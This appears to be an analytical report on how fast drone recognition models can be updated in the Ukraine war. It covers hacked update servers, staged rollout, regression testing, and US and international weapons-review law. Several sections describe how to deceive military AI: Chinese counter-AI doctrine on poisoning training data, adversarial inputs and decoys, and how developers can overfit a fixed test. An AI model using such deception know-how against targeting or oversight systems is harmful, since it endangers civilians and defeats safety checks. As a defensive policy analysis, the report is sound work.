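An enemy who can get into the system that distributes updates doesn't need to influence the training images. Attackers have targeted several such systems during the war.

Russian Hackers for the Front is a volunteer group that makes modified software for DJI drones. The software, called 1001, removes the manufacturer's limits on where, how high and how far a drone can fly, and hides the drone from equipment that reads its identification signal. The group doesn't offer 1001 for public download. Service centres install it with special laptops, which receive new versions from the group's servers.

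The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* reports that in July 2025 somebody broke into those servers, displayed false messages on the laptops and shut the servers down. The developers called the risk of malicious code "extremely low". Shakirov's *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network* reports that they later said they had checked the versions installed during the week before the attack and found no changes. But they had already told hundreds of service centres to stop using the laptops.

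The attack disrupted the supply of drones but, as far as anyone knows, altered none of them. Shakirov used the group's figures to estimate that the centres had been converting about 500 to 560 drones a day. At that rate, each week without the laptops would delay roughly 3,500 to 3,900 drones. The group's figures are hard to verify, and Russian units had other ways to modify DJI drones, so the real effect may have been smaller.

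Nobody claimed responsibility. Ukraine's military intelligence and a volunteer group, the IT Army of Ukraine, had both taken credit for a similar attack in February 2024, which stopped users of another Russian project from updating their drone controllers.

A more recent attack did put malicious code into an update. Quantum Systems, a German company, makes the Vector reconnaissance drone, which the German and Ukrainian armed forces use. Militarnyi's *Cyberattack on Quantum Systems* (2026), citing the German magazine Der Spiegel, reports that hackers placed the code on the company's internal update server, disguised as a new version of its mission-planning software. The code spread to servers belonging to the German military and other customers before it was discovered during an inspection, but it did not reach the drones.

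The company, which had detected the attack in late October 2026, said that it had contained the threat and that operators had never been at risk. The German military still temporarily grounded all its drones from the company. Jyllands-Posten's *Tysk droneproducent udsat for cyberangreb fra fjendtlig aktør* (2026) adds that the German defence ministry would not discuss the readiness of its equipment, for security reasons. As with the Russian laptops, grounding the drones was a reasonable precaution, but it also gave the attackers part of what they presumably wanted.

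The standard protection against malicious updates is a digital signature. The manufacturer uses a secret key to compute a code from the update file, and the drone rejects any file whose code doesn't match. This stops an enemy who intercepts the file on its way to the front, but not one who has broken into the company and can get a malicious file signed. Manufacturers can make that harder by keeping the key on a computer with no network connection and requiring two people to approve each release. These steps probably add minutes or hours rather than days.

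The German case also suggests that it helps to pause before sending an update from the customer's server to the drone, because the pause gave somebody a chance to find the malicious code. An army that pushed every update straight to its drones would not have that chance.

Users also need a way to return to an earlier version, called a rollback. Once a service centre had installed 1001, nobody could restore the drone's original software. If the attackers had tampered with 1001, the drones might have been difficult to clean. A 7-megabyte recognition model is small enough that most drones could store the previous version as well. After a rollback, however, the older model will still miss whatever the update taught the new one to recognise.

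### One fault on every machine

On 19 July 2024, an update from CrowdStrike, an American security company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted hospitals and airlines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the company withdrew the faulty file after only 78 minutes, but many computers that had already loaded it kept crashing each time they restarted. It took until 29 July for about 99% of the affected program's Windows installations to be back online.

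The update was the kind that supporters of fast updating want. CrowdStrike regularly sends customers small files that help its program recognise new methods of attack, without changing the program itself. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition for a new type of file listed 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. Early files accepted anything in the 21st position, so the program never checked it. The file released on 19 July required a check, so the program tried to read a value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

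Several checks had missed the mismatch. The company's tests accepted anything in the 21st position, and the software that approved each file treated all 21 values as available. Several earlier files of the same type had worked, which presumably made the next one look safe.

An update to a recognition model could cause much the same kind of failure. Suppose the old version has 20 categories, and engineers add "striped truck" as the 21st. If nobody changes the guidance software that reads the model's output, that software might ignore the new category, confuse it with another or crash. New weights are only data, just as CrowdStrike's file was, so reviewers might easily treat them as less risky than a change to the program. The plan by West and colleagues to let specialists change models within agreed limits would need to include a test of the complete drone software.

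A US Navy exercise in May 2025 came closer to this kind of shared failure in a military system. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that more than a dozen drone boats using Lattice, autonomy software from the American company Anduril, failed to follow instructions and then stopped automatically. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a critical blog post drawing on the same newspaper, adds that the Navy was trying to launch 30 boats and that crews worked until 9 a.m. the next day towing boats ashore. Four sailors wrote warnings in a follow-up report. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

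Anduril replied that several boats had needed towing because of a software fault, which it fixed before testing resumed. Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* quotes the company as saying of its development work in general, "we do fail … a lot". Anduril argued that a system that is 85% right and available now is better than a perfect one that arrives too late. A spokesperson also described two crashes of its Altius drone as "isolated examples" among hundreds of tests, though DroneXL (2025) notes that she gave no success rate.

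Anduril is right that exercises are a good place to discover faults, but that is a reason to test updates, since an army that skips the exercise will discover the same faults in combat. One of the company's own examples suggests that testing needn't take long. Routine checks before a demonstration of its Altius drone revealed a software fault that made the launch tube recoil dangerously. The company stopped, fixed the fault and flew the drone successfully two days later.

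### Sending an update to a few drones first

After the outage, CrowdStrike began releasing these files in stages. A new file goes first to a small group of machines, then to successively larger groups if it causes no trouble for a while. The company withdraws the file if something goes wrong. Customers can also decide when and where to install the files. If the faulty file had first gone to only 1% of machines, it would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million.

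A drone manufacturer could send a new model to 50 drones, then 500, then all of them. The first group should include every combination of camera and chip, since a fault may affect only one. It should also fly over the same roads, at the same times of day, as drones with the old version, so that the effects of a change in the weather aren't mistaken for a fault in the update.

Staging will reveal a severe failure quickly. If an update cuts a drone's success rate from 70% to 10%, the first 20 flights will produce about two hits instead of 14. A smaller loss is much harder to detect. To identify a fall from 70% to 60% with reasonable reliability, the manufacturer would need results from about 350 flights with each version.

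Rare mistakes are even harder to catch through staged release. Suppose an update raises the chance of hitting a civilian vehicle from one in 1,000 flights to four in 1,000. There is still an 82% chance that none of the first 50 flights will hit one. Staged release therefore can't replace tests on stored footage, where engineers can check the model against thousands of civilian vehicles without endangering anyone.

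Single-use drones make a faulty update harder to detect and withdraw. When a computer crashes, it usually stops reporting to the company, which is a warning, but a strike drone stops reporting whether or not it hits its target. The manufacturer has to rely on recorded video and on pilots who have time to report what happened. It also can't withdraw an update from a drone that is flying without a data link.

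### What a bad week costs on average

Faulty updates make surprisingly little difference to the invented fast updater from the simple model. Its drones succeed 70% of the time for six weeks and 20% of the time for the three weeks in which the enemy is deceiving them. Now suppose that one update in five is faulty and cuts success to 10% for a week before anyone fixes it. On average, that costs each nine-week cycle 0.2 × (0.70 − 0.10), or 0.12 weeks' worth of successful attacks:

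Average success = (6 × 0.70 + 3 × 0.20 − 0.12) / 9 = 0.52

The average was 0.53 without the faulty updates, and it would still be about 0.47 even if every update failed for a week. A commander who looked only at this average might reasonably conclude that testing is a waste of time.

But adding a day of tests to each response lowers the same average by only about half a percentage point, and the tests make up for that loss if they reduce faulty updates from one in five to about one in eight. If testing caught every faulty update, an army could spend up to about two and a half days on it and still do better than it would without the added tests. That is enough for the sort of two-day fix that Anduril described, but not for a month on a test range.

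The average also hides harm to people who aren't targets. Suppose the army launches 1,000 drones a week, and one in 1,000 normally hits a civilian vehicle, but one in 20 does during a faulty week. That week would produce 50 such strikes, about as many as the other 51 weeks of the year combined. If one update in five is faulty, the army should expect slightly more than one such week a year. Its average success would fall by about one percentage point, the same as before, because the formula counts a strike on a civilian vehicle as a miss.

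The same is true of strikes on the army's own side. Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed vehicles, so a model that recognises one army's trucks may well recognise the other's. An update that worked well behind Russian lines could be dangerous near the front, where both armies' vehicles appear in the same picture. An army that wants to limit these errors needs a separate ceiling for them, whatever the law requires, because no plausible increase in hits on trucks would look like a reason to stop.

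### Cheap drones and human confirmation

Supporters of fast updating can reply that most drones are cheap and fly only once, so a faulty version wastes some drones and is lost with them. If a person also confirms every target, the software's mistakes should rarely kill anyone.

This is a good reply when the software only suggests targets and the pilot has a clear picture and time to look. It also works fairly well for terminal guidance on an empty road, where a tracking failure will probably mean losing a drone and little else. In those conditions, an army can sensibly accept more risk to get an update sooner, especially if its pilots can switch the new software off.

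Operator confirmation works less well if the update produces many more false boxes. In the invented example of the civilian lorries, suppose an operator correctly rejects 90% of the boxes around them. The operator would then wrongly confirm 0.9 lorries per 1,000 vehicles with the old model and 3.6 with the new one. Confirmation makes both models much safer, but the new one still endangers four times as many lorries and gives the operator more boxes to check. Confirmation also doesn't catch vehicles that the model fails to mark.

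The drone's price matters only to its owner, but a malfunction can endanger other people. The captain of the capsized support boat was on the same side as the vessel he was towing, and nobody had armed it to attack him. An FPV drone that loses its target still carries explosives when it comes down.

Operator review and quick corrections don't help once a drone chooses its own target without a link to a person. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia computer module and unencrypted object-recognition software in the drone's wreckage. If an update makes such a drone more likely to mistake a bus for a military truck, no operator can reject the label and nobody can send a correction during the flight. After a day of tests, an army could reasonably release a model that draws boxes around objects for pilots, but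 keep the same model off drones like this one until it had checked it against thousands of pictures of civilian traffic.

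## Can testing rules and weapons law keep up with weekly updates?

US rules are stricter for a drone that picks its own targets than for one that only suggests them. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The directive is one of the few public documents that specify what should happen when a weapon's software changes, though neither Ukraine nor Russia has to follow it.

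Terminal guidance and software that points out possible targets both count as semi-autonomous as long as the operator chooses the target. But the choice has to be fairly specific. An operator can select a particular formation of tanks, but a drone told to attack any tank of a certain model would count as autonomous. By this standard, the Hornet is semi-autonomous when an operator confirms its targets, and Russia's V2U is autonomous.

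### What Directive 3000.09 requires after a change

Once either kind of weapon has passed its first operational tests, any further change has to go through "appropriate" checks to make sure that critical safety features still work. Testers should use automated tools, such as simulation, whenever feasible. If the change adds a new operating state, they may also have to study how the weapon behaves in that state. New weights usually don't change the operating states, so a retrained model would normally get the lighter checks.

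Most autonomous weapons also need a senior review. Three top officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some supervised systems that defend bases, crewed vehicles or drones against enemy equipment. The exemption for supervised systems probably covers many interceptors.

A modified weapon must go through the senior review again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. The directive does not define "substantially", so it is unclear whether retraining a weapon against a new countermeasure requires another review. For example, officials might approve a truck-hunting drone on the assumption that the enemy will use netting. If the enemy uses stripes instead and engineers retrain the drone,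 both the algorithm and the expected countermeasure have changed, even though the drone still hunts only trucks.

Officials could avoid repeated reviews by approving the drone from the start for visual disguises in general, with fixed limits on its errors. The 2023 text allows this because a change within the scope of an earlier approval needs no new review. An eight-week review for each change would cut the hypothetical fast updater's average success from 53% to about 38%.

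In an urgent case, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The waiver doesn't cover the retesting or the separate duty to have lawyers review modifications.

The directive also supports fast updating. Before officials approve an autonomous weapon for fielding, tests have to show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. But little public evidence shows how the senior review works in practice. Lawfare reports that in 2019 the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through it. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) adds that people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means, which matters because the label decides whether three senior officials have to meet.

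### When does a retrained model become a new weapon?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires any state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but it conducts its own legal reviews, and Directive 3000.09 requires them for modifications to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

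The treaty doesn't define "new". A 2006 guide from the International Committee of the Red Cross says that reviews should cover an existing weapon if a modification alters its function. The guide also covers weapons that pass a review and then change, but it doesn't say how big the change has to be.

This leaves two ways to interpret retraining. Under a narrow interpretation, a drone retrained to hunt military trucks better still has the same function, so its old review stands. Under a broad one, new weights are a modification because they can change how the drone treats every object it films, and weekly retraining would require 52 legal reviews a year for each model.

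There is a good argument for the broad reading when a drone chooses its own targets. The law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from military targets, and such a drone does this mostly through its model's weights. In the earlier invented example, an update raised the share of civilian lorries among the vehicles marked as military from 12% to 32%. The drone's stated function did not change, but a lawyer who had approved the old model because of its low error rate would want to know about the update. The narrow reading is more convincing when an operator has a clear picture and confirms each target.

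Lawyers could also approve a weapon for stated targets, surroundings and error rates, and review it again only when an update takes it outside those limits. That would serve the purpose of Article 36 without requiring a legal review every week. But the legal review would then depend on the engineers' measurements, so a poor test set would make the legal opinion unreliable.

Article 36 doesn't oblige states to publish their reviews. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether either army in Ukraine has ever reviewed a model update.

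### What Ukraine approves

In March 2025 Ukraine had no legal or policy definition of an autonomous weapon, CSIS reported, so it had no formal boundary like the one in the American directive.

Ukraine codifies autonomy modules separately from the drones that carry them, in line with NATO standards, and then takes the modules into official service, which speeds up buying. CSIS describes an order for 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when Ukraine was building nearly 2 million drones a year, as an early step.

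A catalogue entry suits hardware better than software, because a module can keep the same entry while its recognition model changes every week. No published Ukrainian rule seems to set out what has to happen before new weights reach the front. Avengers' validation set would be a natural check, but nothing public shows that manufacturers must use it for each update. The usual safeguards are probably the manufacturer's own tests and complaints from pilots, though stricter rules may exist in secret.

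West and colleagues admire the speed of this kind of improvisation but are uneasy about it. They warn that informal changes, such as the 2022 camouflage patch, can bypass quality checks and leave units with drones that don't work together. They want an AI equivalent of the written engineering instructions that the Australian Army uses to control changes to its vehicles.

### The American turn towards speed

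The office of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation independently checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Under Directive 3000.09, it also directs the retesting of weapons that have changed. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its permanent staff by about half, to 46. He argued that some of its work was redundant and slowed the delivery of weapons, and he expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, warned that such a small staff might be unable to oversee critical programmes. The Pentagon's next budget request proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

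If just 20 weapons received weekly updates, the office would face 1,040 new versions a year, or about 23 for each member of staff, on top of its other work. Even before the staff cut, it could hardly have examined each one closely. The cut is therefore a weaker objection to fast updating than it looks, provided that experienced people design the automated tests that replace the office's close review and somebody competent approves them.

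In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy that requires the latest frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems) to reach military users within 30 days of public release. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the department had "historically not deployed AI to its full potential", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

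The 30-day target is a poor guide to how fast the Pentagon could update a drone. A frontier model is far too large for a cheap drone's chip, and the 30 days start when a company releases a model, not when an enemy paints a truck to fool the drone. Another order in the same strategy may help retraining more. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, gave its branches 30 days to deliver up-to-date catalogues of their data, so that developers can find out what data exists.

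The target leaves a gap in testing. The Pentagon's manual for testing AI in realistic conditions, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), excludes generative AI until suitable procedures mature. The manual therefore covers an ordinary recognition model on a drone but not most of the models with the shortest deadline.

President Trump went further in June with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires it to review the directive every year after that. Any of the directive's 2023 wording may therefore change. The memorandum blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption" and describes competitors as fielding military AI with little regard for human oversight.

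The memorandum still requires testing and calls for AI that is robust outside its intended operating conditions. It also requires that no company be able to "materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A manufacturer therefore couldn't send new weights over the air to American drones every week on its own authority, though officials could presumably approve a series of updates in advance.

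US officials and senators have shown the same impatience over defence against drones. In October 2026 a spokesperson for the counter-drone task force said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). The Senate Appropriations Committee likewise criticises the military's "slow and incomplete application of lessons from modern battlefields" in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

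Congress, meanwhile, is considering tighter oversight. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that urges the Pentagon to make the most of autonomous weapons but would also write the existing senior review into law. Weapons would have to record how they selected targets, and the Pentagon would log failures and near misses in one place. Such a log could be very useful for tracking updates that go wrong, which armies rarely make public. The Arms Control Association points out that the draft makes the same testing office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut responsible for ensuring that these weapons work against "adaptive adversaries".

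### Approving limits instead of versions

An army that wants weekly updates can approve its process for making them, along with limits that every new version must meet. West and colleagues want commanders to approve such limits in advance, including limits on what inputs a model may receive and how far mission settings may vary. Specialists would then test each update in a local simulation before loading it onto working drones.

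The 2024 testing manual supplies many of the missing details. Test plans have to explain how often engineers train a model and which regression tests follow. Programme managers have to decide in advance what would trigger new operational testing after fielding. Testers have to consider whether shrinking a model to fit a different chip has made it perform worse, and they have to support ways of going back to an earlier version. They should automate as much as possible.

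An automatic regression test can be quick. Suppose officials approved a model that marks 1% of civilian lorries as military, and set a ceiling of 75 mistakes in 5,000 stored pictures of civilian lorries. At 33 milliseconds a picture, the test takes less than three minutes on the drone's chip. An updated model that still has a 1% error rate will make about 50 mistakes and almost always pass. One whose rate has doubled to 2% will make about 100 and pass less than 1% of the time. The bad update in the earlier invented example, with a 4% error rate, would make about 200.

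Similar tests could set a minimum for each type of military vehicle. Collecting the pictures and choosing the limits is the hard part, but an army can do most of that before it needs the update.

Engineers can also defeat a fixed test without meaning to. If they try 200 versions that all have a 2% error rate, one will probably pass by luck. They may also learn which test pictures the model gets wrong and train it to handle those. To prevent this, the manual requires testers to keep an independent set of pictures hidden from the developers. The set should include pictures unlike the training data and grow over time. Ukraine is well placed to do this, because companies already train their models inside a platform that the defence ministry controls. The ministry could run the hidden test there and tell the company only whether its model had passed.

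The limits should also be measured against the version that officials approved. Suppose each weekly update is allowed to raise the error rate on civilian lorries by up to 0.2 percentage points over the previous version. After 20 updates, the rate could have risen from 1% to 5%. Directive 3000.09 avoids this problem in principle, since it compares a modified weapon with the one that officials previously approved.

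The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* acknowledges that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components. A stored regression test shows only whether a model has become worse at the things somebody thought to measure, so a version that passes still needs a staged release.

### Two updates, two levels of review

Imagine that officials have approved a drone to find and attack military trucks without an operator. Engineers now propose two updates. One adds pictures of striped trucks to the existing "military truck" class. The other adds a new class, "military pickup", because enemy soldiers have started driving pickups to the front.

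| | Striped trucks | Military pickups |
|---|---|---|
| Intended targets | The same | New |
| Earlier results to compare with | Yes, for plain trucks and civilian lorries | None for this class |
| Civilian vehicles most at risk | Lorries and vans with bold markings | Every civilian pickup |
| Output of the model | Same categories | An extra category that the guidance software must handle |
| Suitable check | Automatic tests within approved limits, then staged release | New target data, complete-system tests, and senior and legal review |

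The striped-truck update can go through in a day or two if the original approval covered visual disguises. The target is still a military truck, and officials have already decided how many mistakes they will accept. Engineers need some new test pictures, including civilian vans with striped logos, but most of the old test still applies.

Officials can't assume that the error rate they accepted for trucks is also acceptable for pickups. Suppose 10 military and 400 civilian pickups use a road. A model that finds eight of the military pickups and wrongly marks 1% of the civilian ones will mark 12, of which four, or one in three, are civilian. In the earlier truck example, the same 1% error rate meant that about one in eight marked trucks was civilian. A regression test can't determine whether the higher share is acceptable, so someone with the authority to decide has to do so.

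The delay also matters less for pickups. During an eight-week review, the drone can keep hunting trucks, and a pilot with another drone can still attack a pickup after looking at it. Holding back the striped-truck update that long would leave the drone failing at the job officials approved it for.

If an operator confirms every target, both updates could move faster because Directive 3000.09 would not require the senior review for either, though both would still need retesting. The pickup update would still deserve more care than the other, because a tired operator who sees a box around a pickup may assume the software marked it correctly.

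A rule based on class names would be easy to get around. A manufacturer in a hurry could add pictures of pickups to the "military truck" class and describe the update as routine. Training too heavily on stripes could have a similar effect by accident. The automatic test should therefore include many vehicles that the drone has no permission to attack. If the approved model marked two out of 1,000 pickups as targets and the new one marks 300, the update has added a class of target.

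## Would fast updating work in a different war?

Ukraine's engineers can correct a model after it fails because the war has lasted for years, the front moves slowly and the two armies meet along it every day. Other wars may lack some or all of the conditions that help them:

| Condition in Ukraine | How it helps | Where it may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Years of fighting | Leaves time for many corrections | A war decided in its first days |
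| A fairly stable front | Keeps terrain and targets similar from month to month | A rapid advance, or a campaign across an ocean |
| Daily contact | Supplies pictures and exposes failures | War at sea or over long distances |
| Engineers near the units | Lets pilots report a fault and try the fix | An overseas force, or an island under blockade |
| Cheap, expendable drones | Makes failures affordable and soon replaces old versions | Missiles, aircraft and air defence |
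| Working data links | Carry footage back and updates out | An enemy that can destroy communications |
| Tolerance of failure | Allows rough versions into use | Any weapon whose single error could kill many people |

Daily contact with the enemy is probably the hardest condition to reproduce. Ukraine used more than 200,000 drones a month on average in 2025, up from about 10,000 in 2024, according to Molloy. Vorobiov told the CSIS panel that his army corps, which covers about 100 miles of front, had destroyed up to 9,000 aerial targets in seven months. Ukrainian pilots also earn points for kills, and The Strategist notes that this gives the government more data for training AI.

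The front is also close enough for soldiers to train there. When Vorobiov set up an air-defence school away from the fighting and asked brigades how many soldiers they would send, the brigades said none, because it was faster to train people on the battlefield.

Even so, some approvals in Ukraine are slow. Dignitas Ukraine, a non-profit that helps the army with technology, waited nine months for officials to certify a mobile drone-repair workshop, although Dignitas had written the criteria itself.

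### A war decided in days

The Institute for the Study of War's *A Defense of Taiwan with Ukrainian Characteristics* reports that major changes can spread along Ukraine's thousand-kilometre front in as little as two to three weeks. Even at that speed, a major change would not finish spreading before a ten-day war ended.

The fast updater from the simple model (70% success normally, 20% while deceived) needs three weeks to respond. If the enemy has a working disguise ready at the start of a ten-day war, the war ends before the fix is ready, and the average stays at 20%. A hardened model that resists the disguise and succeeds 60% of the time does three times as well, even if nobody can update it for half a year, though the fast updater did better over a long war.

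A three-day response would prevent many failed strikes in a ten-day war, but fewer than if the strikes were evenly spread, because attackers strike most heavily at the start. In the American and Israeli campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). That is about 410 a day after the first day. In a ten-day war with the same pattern, nearly 40% of the strikes would come in the first three days, and average success would be about 51%, compared with 55% if the strikes were evenly spread. The early targets may also matter most. Iran's supreme leader, for example, was killed on the first day.

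These figures are useful here only for their timing. Klare (2026) explains in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the Pentagon used a data-fusion program called Maven to identify priority targets. That is a different task from recognising a truck through a drone's camera.

A deception planned for the opening of a war only has to work once. Ynet's *Not just missiles and jets* reports that before their first massive strike on Iran's nuclear and missile sites, Israel and the United States put out inflatable aircraft and camouflage nets at their bases and moved armoured vehicles in staged manoeuvres. They wanted to mislead people studying satellite pictures, not a recognition model. But even if Iran had learned to spot every inflatable by the next morning, it would have gained very little, because the strike would already have happened.

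Planners can't know in advance which wars will be short. Russia expected a quick victory in 2022, and some of its soldiers packed parade uniforms. Nearly nine months after the first strikes on Iran, the war there still had no decisive outcome. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. An army prepared only for the first week of that war would have needed updates for the eight months that followed.

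### Too few encounters at sea

Suppose a trick cuts a drone's success rate from 70% to 20%. A unit that makes ten attacks a day will get about two hits instead of seven, and should suspect a problem by evening. A navy that attacks one ship a week would need more than two months to collect as much evidence, and by then the enemy may have repainted the ships or lost them.

Pictures would be scarce too. If each encounter produced 50 usefully different pictures of a disguised ship, the navy would need 40 encounters to collect 2,000. At one encounter a week, that would take most of a year.

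Navies do have some advantages. An enemy has far fewer warships than trucks, and warships are large. A navy can also photograph them in peacetime from satellites, aircraft and harbours. Engineers could therefore build a good model before a war, then edit the pictures to add paint and nets. China appears to be working on recognising warships. *China's Military AI Wish List*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found numerous Chinese military requests for technology to detect American naval assets.

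Taiwan could face a short war fought largely at sea. A Royal Australian Air Force summary of the subject doubts that Taiwan will copy Ukraine's drone tactics, and concludes that any robotic defences would have to be maritime, fast and built into plans for the earliest response. A blockade could last for months, which would give engineers more time, but they might have trouble exchanging data with the ships and drones they needed to update.

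Recent experience shows why an army can't assume its links will keep working. Iran hit radars and satellite communications at American bases in five Gulf countries, according to *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower* (Scanlon, 2026). In RUSI's *Trump is hailing his military success* (2026), the air-power analyst Christoph Bergs called this a deliberate pattern.

A poor link slows the collection of footage more than the delivery of updates. At 10 kilobits a second, a small model takes about an hour and a half to send, but one hour of video at 2 megabits a second would take more than eight days. If someone on the ship picked out 2,000 still pictures of 20 kilobytes each, sending them would take about nine hours. A navy that expects bad links therefore needs people or software on board to choose the right pictures, and perhaps a computer to retrain the model there.

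### When one failure is too many

Learning from failure costs more when each interceptor is expensive. Vorobiov put the price of an interceptor drone at about $1,000, so an army that wasted 20 of them while discovering a new Russian trick would lose about $20,000. Interceptor missiles cost millions of dollars each. At $3 million apiece, wasting 20 would cost $60 million, plus the damage from whatever they failed to stop.

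The enemy can also destroy the launcher. Captain Max Maslii, whose brigade defends Kyiv, told the CSIS panel that Ukraine keeps systems such as the Patriot away from the front because Russia would destroy them there. That protects the equipment, but its crews see less of the daily contest that drone pilots learn from.

Air defences also face deception. *ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy Wreckage A Reminder Of Ongoing Spying* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026) describes wreckage showing that American forces have used ADM-160 decoys, small aircraft that imitate larger ones on radar, over Iran. If an air-defence crew retrains its software to ignore these decoys and the software then ignores a real bomber, the bomber may kill the crew before they can report the regression.

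Aircraft are somewhere in between, since they return from most missions with recordings but their software is slow to change. In *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum*, Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues (2023) studied how American aircraft could adapt more quickly to electronic threats. They concluded that faster adaptation would require changes to policy, training and requirements, and investment in software standards and in computing and connectivity during the mission, so a better retraining team would be only a small part of the solution.

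Some errors are intolerable whatever the weapon costs. On the first day of the Iran war, a strike on a primary school in Minab killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils. Klare cites a New York Times report that an investigation had found the United States responsible. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports that a Ukrainian drone developer said the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. Whatever part AI played, a software correction a week later could not have helped the people in the school.

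An army doesn't have to update all its weapons at the same pace, though. Ukraine already saves its expensive missiles for threats such as ballistic missiles and uses cheaper weapons against Shaheds. It could likewise update the cheap interceptors every week and the missile batteries only after long tests. A mistake in an interceptor's new model would be less serious, because another layer of defence might still stop the target.

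### An enemy that prepares its tricks in advance

Russian crews seem to have improvised most of their disguises, but Chinese officers are writing about deceiving AI before any war has begun. On 20 May 2025 the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, published an article by Kang Ruizhi and Li Shengjie on "counter-AI operations". Kang and Li argue that the United States will rely heavily on AI, so China should learn to anticipate and disrupt American algorithms, according to a summary by Morris, Gao and Wei (2025) in *PLA Watch #5*, a newsletter on Chinese military writing.

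Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes a plan with three targets:

- **Data:** Troops feed the enemy false or corrupted examples, and use coatings and emitters to make one vehicle resemble another. They can even imitate engine vibration.
- **Algorithms:** They exploit a model's weak points with specially made inputs, or move in ways that break the patterns it has learned.
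- **Computing power:** They attack data centres and links physically or through hacking, and flood the area with electromagnetic noise to keep the enemy's computers busy.

All three would also damage the updating process. False examples could end up in the retraining set, and even perfect images would be of little use to engineers if the data centre had been knocked out.

The PLA has practised this kind of deception. In a night exercise at Zhurihe, in the Gobi Desert, the Red side set out decoy guns and imitated the signatures of real units. The Blue side, using sensors and AI-assisted targeting, fired at the decoys and revealed the positions of its own guns. By the time the organisers stopped the exercise, Red had destroyed more than half of Blue's fire units. This account comes from the winning commander and doesn't separate the software's mistakes from those of the people using it. But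 it does show that attacking a decoy may reveal where the drone or shell came from.

If an enemy has stockpiled four disguises and brings out the next as soon as the last one stops working, a defender who takes three weeks to counter each will be deceived for 12 weeks, while one who takes three days will be deceived for only 12 days. A prepared enemy is therefore a reason to harden the first model, but it also makes fast updates more valuable if the war continues.

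China would have trouble knowing whether its disguises worked. It can test them on its own models and on public ones, but presumably not on the secret models in American drones. Zhang and colleagues found many computed attacks impractical, partly because they require so much knowledge of the target model. Inflatable decoys and thermal covers require much less. Chinese companies already sell camouflage that they say hides equipment from radar, infrared and ordinary cameras at once, which would make adding a thermal camera less effective as a defence.

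There is also good reason to doubt that Chinese troops can do what Chinese doctrine describes. Takshashila Institution's *What’s so Intelligent About China’s Warfare?* (2026) describes a gap between what the PLA has demonstrated and what people expect of it, and says PLA writers often treat AI as a shortcut around the force's lack of combat experience. The Decoder reports that the PLA lacks many of the datasets it needs, including classified images of military equipment. Morris and colleagues found that Chinese military authors complain about incompatible systems, data that units don't share, and officers who rely on intuition.

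The PLA is trying to make up for some of this with practice. In 2023 one of its air force drone regiments began making pilots sort real targets from fake ones. In *用好AI为战斗力赋能，“虚拟战场”越来越接近实战*, an article in the PLA's newspaper, 张, 李 and 毛 (2026) describe a Rocket Force brigade that trains against a simulated opponent run by AI. In the drill they watched, the brigade tried to jam an approaching drone, learned that the jamming had failed, and had to aim another weapon at it when it was about a kilometre away. The article gives no results, but practising what to do when a countermeasure fails is sensible training for any army.

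### What other armed forces are doing in peacetime

An army at peace can borrow data, create its own or arrange to get it quickly once a war starts. Britain has borrowed some through its access to Avengers Labs, and Ukraine receives British AI technology in return (Mukhina 2026, *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*). Australia appears to be further behind. A paper from the Australian Army Research Centre says the country's 2024 defence strategy showed a "remarkable lack of learning" from Ukraine, and that Japan, Taiwan and the United States had learned more.

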